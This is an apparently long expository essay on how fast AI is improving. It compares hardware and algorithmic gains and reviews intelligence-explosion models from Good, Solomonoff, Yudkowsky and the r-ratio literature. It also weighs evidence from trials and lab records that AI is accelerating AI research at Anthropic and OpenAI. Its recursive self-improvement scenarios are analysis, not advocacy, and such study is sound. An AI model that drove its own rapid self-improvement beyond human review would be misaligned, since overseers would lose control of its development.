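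| Comparison | Gain from hardware | Gain from methods | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, six fields, to 2013 | Not one figure | 50% to 100% of hardware's | 50% to 67% |
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 9-fold | 58% |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | 20-fold | 50-fold | 43% |
| SAT solvers, 1999–2019 | 27 problems alone | 41 problems alone | 45% |
| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 8-fold | 32-fold | 38% |
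| Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.49-fold a year | 1.57-fold a year | 47% |

(The last row combines Patel and Han's rate for methods and data with Epoch AI's rate for chips.)

Hardware's share is much higher in these comparisons than the 7% to 25% that trend estimates give for chips in AI. One reason is that the trend estimates count higher spending as a separate source of growth, while most of the comparisons leave it out. Excluding spending from the DeepMind factors raises the chips' share from 17% to 27%. Much of the remaining gap could be due to methods whose gains depend on scale, because the trend estimates attribute those gains to methods alone.

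A roughly even split between hardware and software gains may not hold generally. AI Impacts warns that mixed-integer programming drew attention because it had improved so much, and that progress on other optimization problems has been less consistent. The old programs most useful for these tests are also the ones people kept improving.

### Why the trend estimates are still needed

An experiment can show that changing one component causes a gain, and whether that gain shrinks when other components change or grows with compute. The 2024 trend fit could not have revealed the pattern the MIT team found, because its formula let gains from better methods depend only on the date. Epoch AI notes that earlier estimates mostly did not account for methods whose benefits depend on scale, or for better data.

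But experimenters can only test methods they know about and can afford to run. Leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, though a trend fitted to their models' results still includes the effect of those methods. The MIT experiments also cover no innovations after 2023, so they leave out reasoning models. One estimate the team cites is that introducing reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, although the models cost more to run. Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind those models probably works better at larger scale too, but it found no conclusive test.

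Even the central claim about LSTMs would be expensive to check directly. Someone would have to train one with the compute of a 2023 frontier model, and no company has a commercial reason to pay for a very large model it expects to be bad.

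## How progress could speed itself up: models of the Singularity

Until recently, people did almost all of the research behind better chips and methods. If AI systems took over that research, each improvement in AI would also improve the researchers, and past growth rates might not predict future ones well. Writers have made versions of this argument for sixty years, first about intelligent machines in general, then about chips, and now mainly about software.

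### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and he thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

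An explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, then 12.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than 2.4 times as good as the first. Good also didn't say how long each step would take. An explosion requires gains that stay large and keep arriving quickly.

The philosopher David Chalmers later gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), reasoning from human-level AI to AI somewhat above that level, and from there to AI far above it. The argument relies on the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and this premise fails in the example above. Chalmers also claimed much less about timing than Good did. In a 2012 reply to critics, he summarized his conclusion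 as superintelligence "within centuries", unless certain conditions prevent it.

### Chips that design better chips

The American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff put dates on the idea by writing equations for it. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists, whose number grows as someone buys more of them. His two equations, with one constant renamed, are

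dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = k × c

Here c is the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers, and k is chosen so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years if the community stays at its original size. Once artificial researchers double the community, the doubling time falls to two years. Combining the equations gives

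dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, a community that is already large grows about four times as fast whenever it doubles in size. For any positive budget R, its size becomes infinite at a finite date. This takes about four and a half years if R is 1 and about 21 and a half years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

In his main example, Solomonoff assumed that ten thousand human-equivalent machines, which would have cost $100 billion in 1985, would cost $100 million forty years later. If $10 million is then spent each year, R is 0.1 and the model reaches infinity after 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had stopped being valid, as it usually is in science, but he thought the scientific community could grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

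Yudkowsky (1996) reduced the argument to a few lines in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list. Computer power doubles every two years. Suppose that the researchers are themselves programs running on the newest chips, and that a doubling always takes them two years of *their* time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

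2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

(If the researchers' speed rose continuously instead of in steps, they would need only about 2.9 years.)

The economist Robin Hanson had objected that intelligence might become harder to improve so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that the researchers don't need to be smarter, only faster. That doesn't fully answer Hanson, because the next doubling might still need more work than the last.

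Ideas for improving chips have been getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Spread over roughly four decades, that is about 14% more research effort for every two-year doubling. If we include this increase in Yudkowsky's sum, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and the total rises from 4 years to about 4.7. The difficulty is therefore growing far too slowly to stop the runaway in his model.

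Manufacturing time is a better reason to doubt it. In Yudkowsky's sum, the eleventh doubling takes about 17 hours, and nobody can manufacture a new generation of chips that quickly. If each generation needed at least three months in the factory, however quickly researchers designed it, the doubling time would shrink toward three months but no further. Computing power would then grow 16-fold a year, which is extraordinarily fast but not a singularity. New designs may also need new factories and data centers, which take years to build. AI could speed up construction too, but construction would still require physical work.

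### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

These examples involve exponential and hyperbolic growth, which are easy to confuse. An exponential quantity has a constant doubling time and never becomes infinite. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last, as in Yudkowsky's sum.

Many people who have written about a Singularity relied on exponential trends. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularize the word, wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady trend in hardware, and expected progress to accelerate only once the new intelligences took over research. He also wrote that the Singularity might never happen if brains were far more powerful than most researchers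 believed and nobody could automate the design of ever more complex chips, because hardware would then level off.

In *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil traces the doubling of computing power back to the punched-card machines of the 1890 US census and gives a doubling time of 18 months. At that rate, computing power grows about 100-fold each decade but remains finite in every year, so the Singularity he dated to 2045 in a 2005 book is a singularity only in the loose sense.

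Genewein and colleagues point out that in real systems, frictions normally turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. The equations are therefore most useful for working out whether growth would speed up at all, and for how long.

### The software version

Since new chips take so long to make, the modern argument is mostly about software. Better methods can run on existing chips within days, so a software loop could in principle go through many rounds while the hardware stays the same. The usual model has the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues used to forecast time horizons, but with research labor in place of experimental compute:

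growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labor. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as methods get better.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. If L stayed constant, progress would slow for any β above zero. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that past studies of software have found this, so the loop needs something else to keep it going.

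AI researchers could be that something else. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. (This assumes that methods which make models cheaper to train also make them cheaper to run.) Substituting A for L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as methods improve if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. The ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

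Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one year.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less time than the last | 7.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | the same time | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% more time than the last | 13.9 years | 27.9 years |

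In the top row, the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 1/(1 − 2^(−0.1)), or about 15 years, at which point efficiency would be infinite. In the bottom row, progress never stops, but each thousandfold gain takes twice as long as the one before.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so a high r doesn't by itself mean a fast explosion. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 13% less time than the last and the series would end in less than eight years.

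Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a central estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6, an r of 3.6 gives infinite efficiency in less than four years, while an r of 0.4 means that each doubling takes nearly twice as long as the last. The central estimate is above 1, the threshold for explosive progress, but too close to it to settle whether progress would be explosive.

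It would also be hard to tell from early results which side of the line we were on. The first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take 4.4 years in the top row of the table and 5.8 years in the bottom row. A change in spending or a lucky discovery could easily hide a difference that small. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number" for AI, which compares the strength of the feedback with how fast further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone can see an acceleration, and progress can also be very fast while it is below 1.

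### Experiments need chips too

The simple model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Suppose, for example, that research effort is the square root of the product of labor and experimental compute. Doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed then raises research effort by only 41%, and r has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate. If r were 1.2 when labor and compute double together, growth would slow down. If labor had a weight of only a third, which is roughly researchers' salaries as a share of the cost of developing a model in one estimate, r would have to be above 3.

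The weights may also change as the workforce grows, depending on how easily labor can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this using changes in the relative prices of labor and compute at leading AI companies. Labor seemed to replace compute easily when they used total experimental compute, but hardly at all when they accounted for experiments on frontier models getting larger as the models do. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

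People who expect an explosion reply that a million AI researchers would not run experiments the way a thousand people do. They could think for much longer about each test, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. Better methods would also make each experiment cheaper, provided it didn't have to grow. How far small experiments can replace large ones is the crux here, and the MIT team's finding that the most valuable methods help mainly at large scale is bad news for the optimists. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

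C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million does nothing.

They reply that laboratories may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were expanding their compute and looking for such methods. Nobody had much reason to look for the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. An AI workforce with no prospect of more chips would look for that, and might find many improvements. We can't estimate how many from past data, because frontier laboratories have never been in that position.

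### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the argument requires rapid growth to continue through many generations of machines, although research usually gets harder as a field advances. The easy improvements often come first, and a field can run out of good ideas.

The fact that ideas get harder to find isn't enough to refute the r model, which already includes this effect through β. Chip research, for example, became much harder, but transistor numbers still grew about five times as fast each year as research effort, which corresponds to an r of about 5. For the objection to hold, ideas would have to get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and an AI workforce could grow very fast.

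Thorstad's stronger point is that growth would have to continue. A value of r estimated over past decades might not hold for another ten or twenty doublings. Suppose r is 1.2 for the first ten doublings and 0.8 after that. AI methods would become a thousand times as efficient in seven and a half years, and then each doubling would start to take longer than the last. Thorstad would be right that there was no singularity, but a thousandfold gain might still be enough to alarm the people who had worried about one.

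Current AI systems seem to run out of ideas quickly. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT contest, AI agents found cheap improvements early, but their performance roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending more on people brought steadier gains. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples: the agents soon strip the lowest branches, and further searching yields very little. These results come from one narrow contest and today's models, and better models may find improvements that current ones miss.

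Some improvements also have a natural ceiling. If a program uses half of a chip's peak speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. And AI may help with only one part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls by just under half, and further gains in that process barely reduce it until someone improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

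### When some work still needs people

Economists raise the same difficulty about the whole economy. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu discussed whether AI able to do most or all human work would cause "explosive" growth, which they defined as at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

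Clancy based his case on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, inventing something takes many tasks, all of them necessary. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the other half still take as long as before. Progress speeds up only because the people who used to do the automated tasks can help with the rest. With twice as many people on each remaining task, invention takes half as long.

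By the same logic, automating 75% of the tasks makes progress 4 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast, so most of the gain comes at the very end. If automation is slow and steady, progress may not accelerate at all. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the remaining tasks each need 1% more work because ideas are getting harder to find, the effects cancel out and growth stays constant. Clancy thinks this describes the twentieth century fairly well, when machines took over one kind of work after another and US growth per person stayed at about 2% a year.

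Besiroglu answered that more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. If AI could do three-quarters of all tasks, it might take ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling every human input, but those workers would be easy to get. He also thinks the last tasks could be automated quickly. Past inventions each replaced a narrow kind of work and required factories to reorganize around them, whereas one general AI system could take over many tasks at once. Investors would also have a strong incentive to automate whatever tasks were left.

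Clancy pointed out that investors have always had this incentive, yet growth has not accelerated. The two agree more than their probabilities suggest, since both think explosive growth needs either much faster or complete automation. They disagree about how long it would take to automate the last quarter or so of the work. The dispute is easier to settle for AI research than for the whole economy, because AI research has fewer kinds of task, most of them done on a computer.

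### Looking for a singularity in economic data

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that rapid progress in computing can come to dominate economic growth only if information can substitute for other things.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that information products make up 10% of spending and grow 20% a year, while everything else grows 2%. Total growth is then 3.8%. If people respond to cheaper information by spending more on it, until it makes up half of all spending, total growth rises to 11%. But if they still want the same meals and houses, and information's share of spending falls to 5% as it gets cheaper, total growth falls to 2.9%, even though information products are still growing 20% a year.

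Nordhaus applied a similar test to production. If computers and other capital can readily replace workers, the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital should rise toward 100%, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the hypothesis requires, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

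Nordhaus's data come from before the recent boom in AI, and a test of this kind could miss the early stages of a software explosion, because a few companies could improve their methods at an accelerating rate for some time before national income visibly changed. His results are good evidence that computers had not set off an economic singularity by the time he looked, but much weaker evidence about what an AI system that does research would do.

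### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. Their condition for it is a product of three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better methods > 1

The first number is the same as r. Methods have improved about 3-fold a year, and staff and experimental compute have each grown at about the same rate, so the estimate is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The third number is 6.5, which comes from the past relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute. It is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), so doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points.

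The second number, the effect of better AI on research, is the least certain. It has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, for the product to exceed 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised the productivity of the company's whole research effort by more than about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold to reach the threshold.

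By these figures, current AI also falls well short of the simple r model, which assumes that research labor doubles whenever efficiency does. At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about 48%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but that they seem to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the first number. If methods improve 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and productivity at individual tasks overstates the effect on research as a whole because labor is only one of the inputs. If AI had made researchers twice as productive instead of four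 times, the estimate would be about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

An average since early 2025 may also understate what the latest models do. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation leaves out a second, slower loop, in which better AI earns more money to buy more chips. Including that loop can only bring the threshold closer.

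Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. AI could become steadily better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, although a narrow system might discover a learning method that makes later systems much broader.

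In a METR note on the paper, two of its authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. AI companies could make the estimate much better, because the strength of the loop depends partly on how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI researchers, and no company has published that figure.

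## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research: trials and laboratory records

The best-controlled experiments on how much AI speeds up work have studied open-source programmers, who don't build frontier models. The evidence about people who do build them is weaker, because it comes from the companies they work for, which choose which figures to publish.

### Two trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

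The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning experts.

The slowdown is now out of date, since models have improved enormously and the setting was a hard one for AI. The developers knew their projects very well and had only moderate experience with AI tools. After finishing, they believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, so they had overrated its effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. This error still matters because much of the evidence from AI companies consists of employees' estimates of their own productivity.

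METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both results are consistent with no effect. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

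Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI would save 26 of the 100 hours. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial finds a saving of only 10%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. The first trial may have had the same problem. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant's account, describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large open-ended ones.

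Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task took. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which each developer works either always with AI or never. The second design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to join.

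### Unpublished research as a test

Programming is only part of AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the rest, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. The agents received each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

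The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach unlike their own, but these authors knew the questions far better than a conference reviewer would.

Anthropic had a much better result in April 2026, when it gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures success by how much a method closes the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

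But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to improve. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The difference from the NeurIPS test suggests that agents do well when they can check their progress against a score and badly when they have to work out what a good answer looks like. That is a guess from three projects, but it fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks with no checkable answer.

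Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment directly. It deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone on an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

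### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure doesn't account for the code's quality.

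Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The models can be compared fairly because they all start from the same code. But that code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training.

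The broadest of these records is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and it worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured.

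According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorting them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. The ratings may be too generous because the evaluator comes from the same model family. Even with perfect ratings, the index would measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done.

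OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day its research staff worked. This figure measures running time, some of which presumably went into work that failed.

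The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of even the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim can still be true, since a system can do some tasks that take days while needing help with many that take hours.

OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025. Agents probably helped, but the company's compute had also grown considerably, and its data don't separate the two causes. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Naam reads the company's data as showing that AI can still automate only short stretches of research, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

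### Fast tasks in slow projects

Even a spectacular gain on one task may do little for a whole project. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that AI speeds up only the coding:

| Work | Days without AI | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | 40 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Waiting for experiments | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Choosing ideas, judging results, reviewing code | 30 | 30 | 30 |
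| Total | 100 | 64 | 60.8 |
| Speed of the whole project | 1 | 1.56 | 1.64 |

The first tenfold speedup saves 36 days. Making the coding another five times as fast saves only about three more. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

speedup of project = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of time that the accelerated work used to take and s is how many times faster it has become. However large s gets, the project can never go more than 1 / (1 − p) times as fast, which is 1.67 in this example.

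The same formula gives a rough idea of what the 26% in Anthropic's index could mean. Assuming that 26% of the work takes 26% of the time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if Claude did that part instantly and everything else took as long as before. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

The work in the table's last row might even grow. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. It has automated part of the reviewing, and estimates that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so people still have to look for the rest.

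People also use AI for work that they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, nobody would have done the job, so Anthropic didn't save those four years.

This may be why people report larger gains in speed than in value. When METR (2026) asked users of AI tools about their work around March 2026, the users reported being about 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

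Anthropic's staff report even larger gains. In March, 130 employees on its research teams gave a median estimate that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If the employees overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial, the true figure was about 2.7 times. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

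Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what would happen if AI helped employees as much as doing everything four times as fast would, including thinking and holding meetings. The author thinks AI is very unlikely to be that useful, and guesses that even if it were, AI progress would be only 1.75 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives that result if people's work takes up 57% of a project's time and waiting for computers takes up the rest.

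By October, Anthropic's staff were saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. With the same 57%, speeding up all of their work 12-fold would make the project 2.1 times as fast. The staff's estimate could therefore be true of their own work while overall progress only roughly doubled. It would be poor evidence for a doubling, though, because both the 12 and the 57% are little better than guesses.

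### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Another approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster than before, rather than studying individual tasks. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

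The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's version of the ECI. That estimate includes unreleased models. Without the newest of these, it was about 1.7, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He concedes that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. Naam had argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* in September, before METR published its results, that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A 1.9-fold acceleration doesn't contradict him, because AI can speed up research considerably without making the loop self-sustaining.

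Faster progress at a company that uses a lot of AI doesn't prove that AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast if the overall pace has doubled, or about 1.24 times as fast if the pace has risen only 1.3-fold. METR's interviews suggest that AI has helped mainly by assisting human researchers, and much less by working autonomously.

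The acceleration may have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, but attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. It also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look faster, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check, it may overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks.

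Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, and that its researchers disagreed about some of the findings.

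I would still give the finding some weight, partly because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. In its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, and promised a separate analysis that would address the policy.

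METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new methods would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. It isn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more skeptical. According to Noahpinion's summary of their analysis, AI progress has accelerated, but each further unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. If it has to keep adding agents to maintain its faster pace, it can do so only while its revenue and chip supply keep growing.

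## The argument that transformation may come before AGI

Faster research at AI companies changes little outside them until people use the results. Some researchers nevertheless expect society to change on a huge scale before anyone builds AGI. Their case rests on four premises:

1. A technology can transform society without being general.
2. AI systems short of AGI can already do valuable work.
3. The cost of that work is falling fast.
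4. People will adopt these systems widely before AGI arrives.

The premise about adoption is the weakest, because it predicts the winner of a race between two processes that are both hard to forecast.

### How large a change, and how general a machine

Karnofsky set the bar at a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, but his more detailed definition suggests that AI might clear it without being very general. AI qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

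- It can do everything human scientists would do, without their help, to develop a technology that then causes such a change.
- It can do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or more than half of all wages, for about what people would cost.
- It causes the change directly, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Only the condition about jobs comes close to requiring AGI. A surveillance system could let governments suppress dissent permanently even if it could do nothing else.

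Tying the condition to the jobs of 2016 keeps its meaning fixed. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that we have probably already automated more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. People moved on to other tasks, so "80% of human tasks" means something different in each century.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also count smaller changes, as long as they are "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo them even with the necessary knowledge and resources. They distinguish three levels:

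| Level | Reach of the change | Precedent | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance or drone swarms, using existing techniques |
| Transformative | Most important parts of life | Electricity | Computers that people control in ordinary language |
| Radically transformative | Human progress and well-being as a whole | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically useful tasks |

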